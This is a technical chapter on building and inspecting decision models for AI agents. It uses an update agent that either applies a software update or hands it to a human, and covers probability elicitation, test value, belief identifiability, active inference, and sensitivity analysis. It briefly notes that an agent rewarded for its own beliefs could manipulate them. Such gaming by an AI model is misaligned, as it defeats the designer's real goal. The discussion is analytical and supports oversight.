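Real networks still need many probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij et al., 2013) describes a model for choosing treatments for oesophageal cancer at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The whole influence diagram needs almost 3,000 probabilities. The team began with the 40 variables that describe the tumour and its spread, which need about 1,000. A table listing every combination of those variables' values would need over a trillion, even if each variable had only two values.

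### Getting the numbers and checking them

The team found hardly any usable figures in published studies, and the Netherlands has too few such patients to estimate the probabilities from hospital records. So the team asked two cancer specialists for the probabilities and kept the records for evaluating the model.

The usual ways of asking the doctors for probabilities didn't work well. When they marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks so that they looked good. They struggled to imagine a hundred patients with the same rare combination of characteristics. Choosing between lotteries took too long and often involved rare or unethical situations. The team therefore wrote each question in ordinary language beside a scale with both numbers and words, and the doctors answered 150 to 200 questions an hour. Getting the 1,000 probabilities took about two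 months, compared with about two years for drawing the diagram.

A word for a probability can mean different numbers to different people. Earlier studies by van der Gaag and colleagues had placed "improbable" at about 15%, but the doctors used it for 5% or less because oncologists rarely call anything impossible. The update agent would hand over at a fault probability of 15% and apply the update at 5%, so a designer who hears an engineer call a fault "improbable" should ask what probability she means. Van der Gaag and colleagues also warn that quick answers can be quite inaccurate, and they planned to refine the ones that most affect the model's results.

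Some experts won't give a number at all. Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, accepts weaker statements, for example that a fault is more likely after a rushed release. His method turns them into inequalities and works out how plausible each value of the probability is, given those constraints. (Designers can now also ask a language model for probabilities, which need the same checks as an expert's.)

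When records exist, a designer can combine them with an expert's judgement. Suppose the designer gives the engineer's estimate of 5% as much weight as 100 observed updates, five of them faulty. If the company then records 24 faults in 300 updates, the combined estimate is (5 + 24)/(100 + 300), or 7.25%, and the agent should hand over.

Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. Among 400 updates given a 5% probability of a fault, about 20 should be faulty, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 28. A short record is very weak evidence of calibration, because among 20 updates a 5% fault rate produces one fault on average and a 10% rate produces two.

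A calibrated estimate can still be uninformative. Suppose half the updates come from a vendor with a 1% fault rate and half from one with a 9% rate. An agent that rates every update at 5% is perfectly calibrated, and it applies them all for an average of 45. If it instead rates them at 1% and 9% by vendor, it applies the first vendor's updates and hands over the second's, for an average of 64.5.

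### What a test is worth

The agent can also pay to test a particular update. A perfect test raises the expected value from 45 to 97, as the extra arrow in the influence diagram did, so it is worth 52. If the test costs 10, the agent should run it, which leaves an expected value of 87.

The test has value only because its result can change the agent's action. If handing over were worth −1,500, the agent would apply even an update it knew was faulty, so it would have no reason to run the test.

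Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test flags 90% of faulty updates and also 10% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after a flag is

$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9 + 0.95\times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32.$$

Most flagged updates are sound, because sound updates are so much more common.

| Test result | Probability of result | Fault probability afterwards | Apply | Hand over |
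|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.86 | 0.6% | 93.6 | 40 |
| Flag | 0.14 | 32% | −254 | 40 |

The agent applies updates that pass and hands over those that don't, for an average of 0.86 × 93.6 + 0.14 × 40 = 86.1. The test is therefore worth 41.1, still far more than its cost of 10. If the test errs equally often on sound and faulty updates, at a rate $e$, its value is 52 − 109$e$. At a cost of 10, it is worth running if $e$ is below about 38%. Above about 48% it is worthless, because the agent would apply the update even if the test flagged it.

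The designer also has to specify whether the test's errors repeat when it is run again. If two runs err independently, a second flag raises the fault probability from 32% to 81%. If the errors come from an odd setting on the test machine, the second run will repeat them, and the probability should stay at 32%.

### Why choices alone don't reveal beliefs

Suppose an observer sees only what the agent does and wants to know its fault probability. Here are two models the agent might have:

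| | Sound: original (0.95) | Faulty: original (0.05) | Sound: altered (0.90) | Faulty: altered (0.10) | Expected value in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now | 100 | −1,000 | 105.6 | −500 | 45 |
| Hand over | 40 | 40 | 42.2 | 20 | 40 |

The altered model doubles the fault probability, halves every payoff in the faulty state and multiplies every payoff in the sound state by 0.95/0.90. The expected values don't change. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general proof. Let $P$ be the original probabilities and $Q$ any others that give every state some chance. Define new utilities by

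$$\tilde U(a,s) = \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,U(a,s).$$

Then $Q(s)$ cancels in every term of the new expected utility:

$$\sum_s Q(s)\,\tilde U(a,s) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

This holds for every action, including any the observer invents as an experiment. Showing the agent test results doesn't help either. The probability of each result in a given state multiplies the same term on both sides, so the two agents also make the same choice after every flag or pass.

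An earlier example replaced the outage with customer refunds, which distinguished an agent that overestimated faults from one that overweighted outages. This worked because the observer assumed both agents valued refunds equally. But an agent with the altered model would also count refunds at half their value when the update is faulty, so nobody could distinguish it from the original.

People do have such utilities, though they may look contrived. In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralysed and she gives him a 10% chance of recovering within the year. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for the policy. An observer who assumed that money is worth the same to her either way would infer that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. The inference is wrong because she values money far more if he recovers and they can spend it together.

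According to Tsakas, some theorists don't mind this ambiguity, since every version of the model predicts the same choices. He replies that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting choices, such as when an investor asks an expert about house prices. A designer also needs to know the belief in order to correct the model. Suppose new records put the fault rate at 8%, and someone enters this figure in both models. In the original, the value of applying falls to 12 and the agent hands over. In the altered model, applying is worth 57 and handing over about 40, so the agent applies.

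Writing beliefs and utilities separately solves this problem because the designer can check each entry against its own source. The designer can compare the 5% with fault records and the 1,000 with the managers' answers about outages, without watching the agent choose. Either entry may still be wrong, but errors in the two entries can no longer hide each other.

Behaviour reveals beliefs when the utilities are known. Suppose an observer knows the payoffs and raises the loss from a fault until the agent hands over. If the agent switches at a loss of 1,100, it believes the probability of a fault is 5%. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers an agent's world model from its policy and goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt well to a wide range of changes in their environment. The behaviour of such an agent determines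 an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, and the model is exact if the agent always acts optimally. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt derive bounds on how well an observer can predict what an agent with a world model will do in a new environment. These results are of limited help for a language model, whose goal is also unknown.

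The same ambiguity can arise again when the designer asks an expert for a probability. Designers commonly encourage honesty with a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed fee minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Suppose an engineer believes that the fault probability is 5%, but money matters twice as much to her if the update is faulty, because she would lose her bonus. Under this rule, she does best by reporting 9.5%.

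Tsakas's solution is to ask the expert about something in which she has no stake. The designer shows the engineer a warning about the update and tells her that there is a 50% chance that it is random noise. She then bets on whether it was noise, first supposing that the update is faulty and then that it is sound. Once she takes the state of the update as given, she has no reason to care where the warning came from, so the bets reveal her probabilities that it was noise. Suppose these are 10% if the update is faulty and 63% if it is sound. Weighted by how likely she thinks each state is, they have to average 50%, which implies that she gives a fault about a 25% chance after seeing the warning. If the warning was noise, her probability of a fault is 0.10 × 0.25 / 0.50 = 5%. Since noise carries no information about the update, this is also the probability she gave a fault before she saw the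 warning. The method assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas describes how to adjust it for people who don't.

### When the true state is missing from the model

As with possible goals, Bayes' rule can't give any probability to a state that the designer left out. Suppose that 6% of the updates that pass the test conflict with a database program that the test machine doesn't have. If the model leaves out this state, the agent calculates a 0.6% chance of failure after a pass and values applying the update at 93.6. The real chance is about 6.6%, which makes applying it worth about 28, so the agent should hand over to the human, provided that the human would notice the conflict.

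More testing makes this worse. A second pass lowers the probability the agent assigns to a fault to less than 0.1%, but the chance of a conflict stays the same. The agent becomes more confident because of evidence that has no bearing on conflicts.

A designer can watch for outcomes that the model considers very unlikely. If the chance of failure after a pass were 0.6%, the chance of five or more failures in 100 such updates would be about 1 in 3,000. Five failures would therefore be a good reason to look for a missing state, but by then the company has lost $5 million. Adding a state called "something else" helps a little because it keeps the agent from becoming certain, but the designer still has to invent the state's probability, its payoff, and the chance that an update in that state passes the test.

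Another approach is to enter a range instead of a single probability. If the engineer says only that the chance of a fault is between 2% and 8%, applying is worth between 78 and 12. The agent then needs a further rule to choose, and the common ones disagree:

| | Value at 2% | Value at 8% | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now | 78 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Hand over | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 |

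Maximising the worst value means handing over, while minimising the largest regret (the shortfall from what would have been best) means applying the update.

Maximising the worst value protects the company if the true rate is 8%, but gives up 38 per update if it is 2%. It also partly mixes beliefs with risk attitude. The agent hands over as if the fault probability were 8%, but would value a warranty that pays out on a fault as if the probability were 2%. A reader who sees the agent act cautiously has to work out whether the probability range is wide because the evidence is poor or because the designer wanted a cautious agent.

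An agent that uses ranges of probabilities may even prefer not to receive information. Suppose the fault probability is known to be 5%, but nobody knows whether the test's green light means pass or fail, so the test is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time. Whichever light comes on, the fault probability could be anywhere from 0.6% to 32%, and an agent that maximises the worst value hands over. It would have applied the update without the test, so it would pay up to $5,000 not to see the light. An agent with a single probability for each meaning of the light could ignore the result.

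None of these rules solves the database problem by itself. The agent's range of 2% to 8% includes the true failure rate of 6.6% only because the engineer happened to be vague enough. If the test narrows the range to well under 1%, the agent applies the update and the company bears the loss.

### Preferences about what the agent believes

Users sometimes care how sure an agent is before it acts. For example, someone might want the update agent to apply an update only if it is very likely to be sound. Milch and Koller's logic for reasoning about beliefs includes statements about how sure an agent is, such as that Iraq is at least 80% sure American casualties will be high or medium. *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, the final version of Bramblett and Srivastava's paper, turns such statements into rules for an agent's own behaviour.

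In the spaceship example, repairs can introduce new faults, and the user would rather risk repairing the robot than the ship. The user therefore asks the robot to repair itself if it is probably broken, and otherwise to repair the ship if the ship is probably broken. Each condition compares the probability that the robot currently assigns to a fault with a threshold. The user writes the rules, and a solver looks for the thresholds that let the robot reach the goal fastest. The goal still refers to the real state of the ship. If the designer rewarded the robot for its beliefs instead, it might earn the reward by manipulating them.

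There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but Bramblett and Srivastava prove that a solver only needs to compare finitely many cases when the number of steps is limited, because many thresholds produce the same behaviour. In the update example, the fault probability after one test is either 0.6% or 32%, so every threshold between these figures has the same effect. Their algorithm divides the possible thresholds into regions of identical behaviour and searches for the best region.

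The algorithm was tested on four problems. In three of them, reaching the goal took more than three times as long with randomly chosen thresholds as with the algorithm's. DESPOT, a general-purpose solver, was also run without the user's rules. Its expected time to reach the goal was 20% lower on a version of the spaceship problem and 13.3% lower on a problem where a robot has to visit a bank and then a shop. But only 7.3% of its spaceship runs were consistent with the user's rules, and none of its shopping runs were. On a third problem, collecting rock samples, DESPOT reached the goal only 0.5% of the time, so the rules can also make a hard problem easier to solve.

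The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the solver sets the probability threshold for "probably". In one version of the spaceship problem, one of the two locally best settings has the robot repair itself at a threshold of 16% or lower, which few users would call a high likelihood. A user who has a specific meaning in mind should limit the thresholds before the search starts. The rules also depend on the world model. For example, an agent told to apply updates only when it is 99% sure would still apply updates that conflict with the database.

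### Beliefs of an agent that forgets

The methods so far assume that the agent remembers what it has seen. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons an AI agent might not. Privacy rules may require it to delete data, or many copies of it may run on different machines without sharing information. Conitzer argues that people who know every probability in the world model still disagree about which beliefs are right for such agents.

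His example is a car whose AI system takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of having done so. Half the drivers are careful and will need one intervention, while the other half are careless and will need two. Each time the system takes over, it must estimate the probability that the driver is careful. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem, after a version in which a woman wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier waking, and they still disagree about whether the answer is 1/2 or 1/3. Calibration can't settle the disagreement, because half of all drivers are careful but only a third of all interventions involve a careful driver, so both answers are correct frequencies.

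The choice affects what the system does. Suppose half of drivers are careful and are corrected once, while the other half are careless and are corrected twice. A gentle correction is worth 5 with a careful driver and nothing with a careless one. A firm correction is worth 2 with a careless driver and nothing with a careful one. These payoffs come from an example in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). Always being gentle averages 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 per driver, and always being firm averages 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, so the system should be gentle. If a gentle correction were worth only 3 with a careful driver, always being gentle would average 1.5, and the system should be firm.

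Whether the system gets this right depends on its decision rule as well as its belief. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only the effects of its present action, which here is one firm correction. Under evidential decision theory, it treats its present choice as evidence of what it does at the other intervention, so with a careless driver it counts both corrections.

| Probability of a careful driver | Decision theory | Gentle worth 5: gentle or firm | Gentle worth 3: gentle or firm |
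|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | causal | 1.67 or 1.33: gentle | 1 or 1.33: firm |
| 1/2 | evidential | 2.5 or 2: gentle | 1.5 or 2: firm |
| 1/3 | evidential | 1.67 or 2.67: firm (wrong) | 1 or 2.67: firm |
| 1/2 | causal | 2.5 or 1: gentle | 1.5 or 1: gentle (wrong) |

An evidential agent with a belief of 1/3 counts the careless driver's second intervention twice, in the probability and in the payoff, while a causal agent with a belief of 1/2 never counts it.

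Conitzer suggests that for practical purposes it may not matter which belief a designer chooses, as long as the decision rule fits it. Tewolde and colleagues build on a general version of this result. With either of the two matching pairs, an agent that has adopted the best possible plan never has a reason to depart from it. The same can be true of an agent with a worse plan, however, and finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Conitzer's earlier work also gives some reason to prefer the causal pair. He showed that in a slightly broader class of problems, evidential reasoning can lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

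The practical risk is that someone edits only one entry. An engineer who finds the figure 1/3 in the car's model might check the drivers' records, see that half the drivers are careful, and change the figure to 1/2. Unless she also changes the decision rule, the system will sometimes be gentle when it should be firm.

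## Goals and beliefs as probability distributions in active inference

The decision models so far use probabilities for what the agent believes and utilities for what it should pursue. Active inference expresses both as probabilities. The framework began in neuroscience as a theory of how brains perceive and act, and researchers now also use it in robotics and machine learning. An active inference agent has one distribution over the outcomes it predicts and another over the outcomes it prefers, and it chooses actions that bring the predicted distribution close to the preferred one. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a recipe for safe and explainable decisions, because a user can encode the agent's goals explicitly in its world model.

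### The parts of the model

The discrete version is a POMDP with a preference distribution in place of a reward. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, describe its four sets of numbers, which the update example would fill in as follows:

| Part | What it specifies | In the update example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of each observation in each state | The agent always sees correctly what happened |
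| B | Probability of each next state after each action | Applying a sound update puts it live, applying a faulty one causes an outage, and handing over defers the update |
| C | Preferred probability of each outcome | 0.70 for a live update, 0.30 − *q* for a deferral, *q* for an outage |
| D | Initial beliefs | The update is sound with probability 0.95 |

The agent scores each plan $\pi$, a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores:

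$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(s)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $Q(s\mid\pi)$ is the probability the agent predicts for state $s$ under the plan, and $P(s)$ is the preferred probability. The risk term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, $\sum_s Q \ln (Q/P)$, which is zero when the predictions match the preferences. $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is certain. Ambiguity is therefore how unpredictable the observations $o$ would be even if the agent knew the state.

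Some versions define preferences over observations instead of states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) shows when the two approaches are close. In the update example they are identical, because each outcome produces its own observation and the ambiguity is zero.

Ambiguity would matter if a faulty update left a fault that showed up only in the error log. With the error rates used earlier, 75% on a faulty machine and 10% on a healthy one, ambiguity would add 0.34 to the score for applying the update. Da Costa and colleagues compare the effect to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where it is easiest to recognise them. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) points out that using the risk term alone is an existing method called KL control, so active inference adds the ambiguity term.

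### How small a preferred probability has to be

Suppose the designer sets *q* at 0.01. The scores are then

$$\text{apply: } 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.70} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx 0.37, \qquad \text{hand over: } \ln\frac{1}{0.29} \approx 1.24.$$

The agent applies the update. The designer might try to make it more cautious by lowering *q*:

| Preferred probability of an outage, *q* | Score for applying | Score for handing over | Choice |
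|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 1.24 | apply |
| 1 in a million | 0.83 | 1.20 | apply |
| 1 in a billion | 1.18 | 1.20 | apply |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.29 | 1.20 | hand over |

The choice changes only when *q* falls below about 6 in 10 billion. Each tenfold cut in *q* adds 0.115 to the score for applying, because the agent multiplies the logarithm of *q* by the 5% chance of a fault.

The logarithm of a preferred probability acts as a utility, so *q* sets how bad the agent considers an outage relative to other outcomes, not how often outages may happen. At *q* = 0.01, an outage falls short of a live update by ln(0.70/0.01), or 4.2, and a deferral falls short by 0.9. The agent therefore treats an outage as less than five times as bad as a deferral. In the original table it is 18 times as bad, with shortfalls of 1,100 and 60. To reproduce that ratio, the designer would have to set *q* at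 about 1 in 8 million. A designer who sets *q* by intuition is unlikely to arrive at that figure, because they will probably ask how often outages are acceptable, and even "one in a million" sounds very strict.

It is safer to write utilities first and then convert them into preferred probabilities. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes a version in which each preferred probability is proportional to $e^{U/k}$, where $U$ is the reward and $k$ is a scale. It concludes that specifying preferences is effectively designing a reward function. If that's right, preferences specified this way are open to all the same errors as a written reward.

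*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) lets a designer state preferences for only some variables. It sets the agent's preferences for the rest equal to its predictions, so those variables add no risk. An agent with no stated preference about outsiders' losses therefore ignores them, just as it did when the utility function left them out. If the designer instead enters 50/50 for "outsiders harmed" and "outsiders unharmed", the agent prefers outsiders' losses to be unpredictable. If a faulty update harms outsiders, this flat preference adds 0.49 to the score for applying the update and 0.69 to the score for handing over, which gives the agent a new reason to apply it.

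### What "risk" means here

An active inference agent has no risk tolerance that a designer could lower to make it more cautious. Its caution follows from the objective and the preferred probabilities, and the risk term splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P] = -\sum_s Q(s)\ln P(s) \;-\; H[Q].$$

The first part is negative expected utility, with $\ln P$ as the utility. The second subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Between two actions with equal expected utility, the agent therefore prefers the one whose outcome is harder to predict, whereas a risk-averse person would usually prefer the other.

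If the designer converts the table's utilities with a scale of about 71, which gives the preferred probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the agent adds $14,000 to the value of applying because its outcome is uncertain. Applying is then worth $59,000, against $40,000 for handing over. The agent keeps applying until the fault probability reaches about 7.1%, whereas the risk-neutral agent stops at 5.45%. Multiplying every utility by ten never changes an expected-utility maximiser's choice, but here it would shrink the uncertainty bonus to a tenth of its size relative to the utilities. To make the agent risk-averse, the designer has to make the utilities concave in dollars before converting them.

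Da Costa and colleagues nevertheless present the objective as risk-averse. They describe a T-shaped maze in which one arm pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom reveals which is which. With two moves, visiting the cue first yields a guaranteed $1,000. Trying an arm first yields either $2,000 or nothing, which also averages $1,000. They report that the active inference agent goes to the cue first, whereas a reward maximiser has no reason to prefer the cue.

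Their formula doesn't produce this caution by itself. With log preferences of 1,000 for the paying arm, −1,000 for the costly one and 0 elsewhere, trying an arm has an average log preference of 0, the same as visiting the cue, and the resulting state is equally uncertain, so the two moves have the same risk score. (The caption to the maze diagram reverses these signs, which would make the loss the preferred outcome.) Da Costa and colleagues accept that a reward maximiser would also go to the cue if the designer entered the loss as −1,001. They object that nobody can say why it should be −1,001 and not −1,005, but anyone choosing *q* faces the same difficulty.

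Random choices can also make an agent look cautious. Some active inference agents pick plans at random, with lower-scoring plans more likely, and an inverse temperature controls how closely their choices follow the scores. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) simulates agents at several values of this setting. At a value of 1 and *q* = 0.01, the update agent would hand over about 30% of the time. An observer might think it is careful, although its scores clearly favour applying.

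### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan and colleagues note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how a designer should specify preferences. They tested four ways of doing so in a three-by-three grid, where an agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. A hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one square, while a soft goal spreads it according to distance from the target. Either kind can be shaped, meaning the designer gives a separate preference for each time step and so marks out a route. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for each of the four ways, over 200 episodes. Six of the 256 possible four-move plans reach the goal.

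| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents succeed in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after the main learning phase |
| Soft, unshaped | Slower still, with a sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% succeed in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

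The shaped agents did better because the designer had already solved the problem for them, but they learned less about the grid. The unshaped agents found all six routes, which might help if something blocked one. The difference between soft and hard unshaped goals is too small to mean much with ten agents of each kind.

More importantly, the unshaped agents sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. Torresan and colleagues traced this to the risk term. An agent that has rarely tried a plan predicts only vaguely where it leads, and a vague prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is.

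For example, suppose the preferred probability is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares. A step scores 4.61 if the agent is certain it will be on a wrong square, and 1.91 if it considers all nine squares equally likely. A familiar plan that passes through three wrong squares and then reaches the goal totals 13.9. A completely unfamiliar four-move plan totals only 7.6, and because lower is better, it looks like the better plan. Hard shaped preferences remove this problem because the preferred square moves along the route with the agent, which reduces the successful plan's total to 0.3.

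The damage was limited because the agents also weighed how well each plan fitted their observations, which counted against unfamiliar plans. It also helped that they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each action, instead of simply following the top-rated plan. Torresan and colleagues see a benefit in trying unfamiliar plans, because the agent learns where they lead.

That benefit does little to offset a mistake that costs a million dollars. Suppose the update agent finds an installation script it has never run, and assigns equal probabilities to a live update, a deferral and an outage. At *q* = 0.01, running the script scores 0.97 and handing over to a human scores 1.24. The lower score wins, so the agent runs the script despite a one-in-three chance of an outage. If it used the same log preferences as utilities, with no bonus for uncertainty, it would hand over.

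### Who has inspected such an agent

The case for calling active inference models transparent is that every part has a label. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) argue that people fluent in such models can audit them directly. They also propose agents that monitor their own reasoning and report on it through a language model. Most of the authors worked at VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems. The proposal is conceptual and includes no test with users. Because the language model producing the reports is itself opaque, an auditor would need to check them against the active inference model.

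Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make the stronger claim that an observer can reconstruct why an agent acted by inspecting its beliefs, preferences, predictions and plans. If the agent acts strangely, they say, the cause lies in its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions and never in the decision mechanism, which always minimises expected free energy. Their demonstration uses another small T-maze, with beliefs they fixed by hand and no outside observer inspecting the agent.

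The grid experiment is evidence against the second part of this claim. Its unshaped agents had the preferences their designers intended, and their vague beliefs about untried plans were reasonable. The bad ranking came from how the objective combines the two, so checking only the preferences and beliefs would have revealed nothing to correct.

The same experiment is encouraging on the first part. Torresan and colleagues could split each plan's score into its terms and see which term had fallen, which suggested softer preferences as a remedy. But they had built the agents themselves, and each agent's environment had only nine squares.

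Constant and colleagues tested preferences that depend on context. Their simulated self-driving car must decide whether to change lanes when doing so may mean crossing a solid line. They gave it a mild preference for reaching the other lane in normal traffic, a much stronger one in an emergency, and a dislike of being honked at. In seven conditions with different lines and sirens, the car behaved as intended. It kept its lane at a solid line in normal traffic, crossed when the line was dashed, and crossed a solid line in an emergency despite the honking. They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and they describe the model as a bespoke module for one task that is not designed to learn from experience.

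Even here, the car's preferences alone are not enough to predict its behaviour. The car starts with a 12.5% belief in an emergency and expects to hear a siren 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. Hearing one siren raises its belief to 50%, halfway between two sets of preferences. An engineer who changed the siren's reliability in part A would change when the car reaches that midpoint, without changing part C.

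*Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) comes closest to making human correction part of the design. A program between the user and the arm holds beliefs about the user's preferences and asks questions chosen to reduce its uncertainty. This resembles the update agent that asked about the size of the loss. But the user corrects the program's estimate of a preference, which is a different task from reading a finished model and finding the faulty entry.

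### When the parts are implicit or learned

Da Costa and colleagues also prove that any reinforcement learner that meets the framework's assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit prediction and preference models. They see this as an advantage because it lets researchers compare the assumptions behind different agents. But it also makes the label "active inference" less informative, because an opaque learner can qualify without containing a preference distribution that anyone could inspect and edit. The update controller that stored only a threshold likewise had no utilities to edit.

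The second difficulty is that larger models are harder to read and correct. A table of transition probabilities is readable for nine squares but would be impossible to write for a camera image, so larger versions commonly use neural networks for parts of the model. In a network, the equivalent of part B is spread across many weights, so an engineer can't correct the chance of a fault by changing one entry. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) goes further and develops a version without a learned world model.

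Part C can remain short in such systems and still reveal little about the agent's goals. Torresan and colleagues report that large applications often treat the reward from a standard training environment as one of the agent's observations and mark high rewards as preferred. Someone reading part C would then learn only that the agent prefers high reward, and would have to read the environment's code to find out what the agent was rewarded for.

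A learned model can keep some readable structure. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) point to AXIOM, which builds its model out of objects and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps. They hope that future agents will learn models of other people's preferences and act on those, but acknowledge that choosing the right kind of model is an open problem. Such an agent would replace the designer's 0.70 and *q* with its own estimates of what the managers want. The managers could check those estimates only if the agent's learned categories still included something they recognised as an outage.

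## Inspecting a model and finding what to change

Every entry in the update example looks reasonable, but a small error in any of them could reverse the agent's choice. Checking the model line by line wouldn't reveal this, because the effect of an error depends on how the entries combine.

### Which entries the choice depends on

Applying the update is worth 45 and handing over is worth 40, so the choice rests on a margin of 5. Sensitivity analysis finds how far an entry can move before that margin is gone. For a risk-neutral agent, changing one entry at a time gives these limits:

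| Entry | Written value | The agent applies the update if the value is | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault probability | 5% | below 5.45% | 9% |
| Loss from a faulty update | 1,000 | below 1,100 | 10% |
| Gain from a sound update | 100 | above 94.7 | 5% |
| Value of handing over | 40 | below 45 | 12.5% |

The gain has the least room for error, but a designer also has to consider how well each entry is known. After hundreds of sound updates, the company can probably state the gain quite precisely. An engineer who puts the fault probability between 2% and 8% can't say which side of 5.45% it is on, so the designer should look at the fault records first.

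Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, call this one-way analysis. They contrast it with n-way analysis, which varies several entries together and tests how robust the whole model is. The second kind is necessary because the limits move. At a risk tolerance of 10,000, the limit on the fault probability falls to 5.18% and the limit on the loss falls to about 1,037. The next table combines that risk tolerance with a 2% error in each of the other two entries:

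| Fault probability | Loss | Risk tolerance | Worth of applying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 1,000 | no limit | 43.9 | apply |
| 5% | 1,020 | no limit | 44.0 | apply |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 42.0 | apply |
| 5.1% | 1,020 | no limit | 42.9 | apply |
| 5.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40.9 | apply |
| 5% | 1,020 | 10,000 | 40.9 | apply |
| 5.1% | 1,020 | 10,000 | 39.7 | hand over |

No single change reverses the choice, and neither does any pair. A designer who tested the entries separately would wrongly conclude that errors of this size don't matter. (The mistake would be cheap here, since the two actions are worth almost the same at that point.)

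The best plan can change more than once as the risk setting changes. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) gives the example of an oil field owner who can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. A risk-neutral owner should drill without testing. At a risk tolerance of $500 million, the owner should test and drill only if the result is positive, a plan worth $5.21 million. At $100 million, the owner should neither test nor drill. Plotting the certainty equivalents of the three plans against risk aversion shows where the best plan changes and what extra caution costs. For example, an owner with a tolerance of $500 million who neither tests nor drills gives up $5.21 million.

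The result also depends on whether the analysis lets the agent change its plan. If the loss rises to 1,500 and the agent keeps applying updates, the value falls from 45 to 20. If the solver runs again, the agent hands over and the value is 40. Decision analysts call the first analysis open loop and the second closed loop. Open-loop analysis suits a rule that engineers have copied onto a device, while closed-loop analysis suits an agent that consults the model each time.

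### Tracing a bad decision to its source

An outage doesn't prove that the agent decided badly, because the model accepts a 1 in 20 chance of one. If people still think the decision was wrong given what the agent could have known, the designer can look for the source in this order:

1. Recompute the choice from the same entries with an exact method. A different answer means that the solver is at fault. For example, a solver that estimates values by simulating 20 updates will draw two or more faulty ones 26% of the time and hand over, even though every entry is correct. Choices that vary between identical runs are a strong sign of this problem.
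2. Ask whether a competent person would have done something that isn't on the list of actions. An engineer might install the update on a tenth of the machines and wait. If any fault shows up there, this is worth about 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 100 = 80.5, far more than either listed action. Sensitivity analysis can't find a missing option, because it only varies the numbers already in the model.
3. Compare the probabilities with records of similar cases. A fault rate well above 5% points to a wrong belief, and a failure that fits none of the states points to a missing one.
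4. Ask the managers to compare outcomes that are certain, such as a 20-hour outage and a bill for $800,000. If their answers contradict the table, or they bring up a harm that it leaves out, the utilities are wrong.
5. If the managers accept the probabilities and the value of each outcome but still reject the gamble, the risk attitude is wrong. With an exponential utility function, their objection should fade as the stakes shrink. If it doesn't, the risk measure may be the wrong kind, or an earlier step may have missed something.

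The first step takes a computer a few seconds, and the later ones take more of other people's time. Risk attitude comes last because an overcautious setting produces the same behaviour as an exaggerated loss or fault probability.

Correcting an entry can make the agent worse if two errors were cancelling out. Suppose the true fault probability is 8% and the true loss is 600. Applying the update is then worth 92 − 48 = 44, so the agent was right to apply it even though both entries were wrong. A designer who corrects only the probability lowers the computed value to 12, and the agent starts handing over. After each correction, the designer should rerun a range of past decisions as well as the one that prompted the search.

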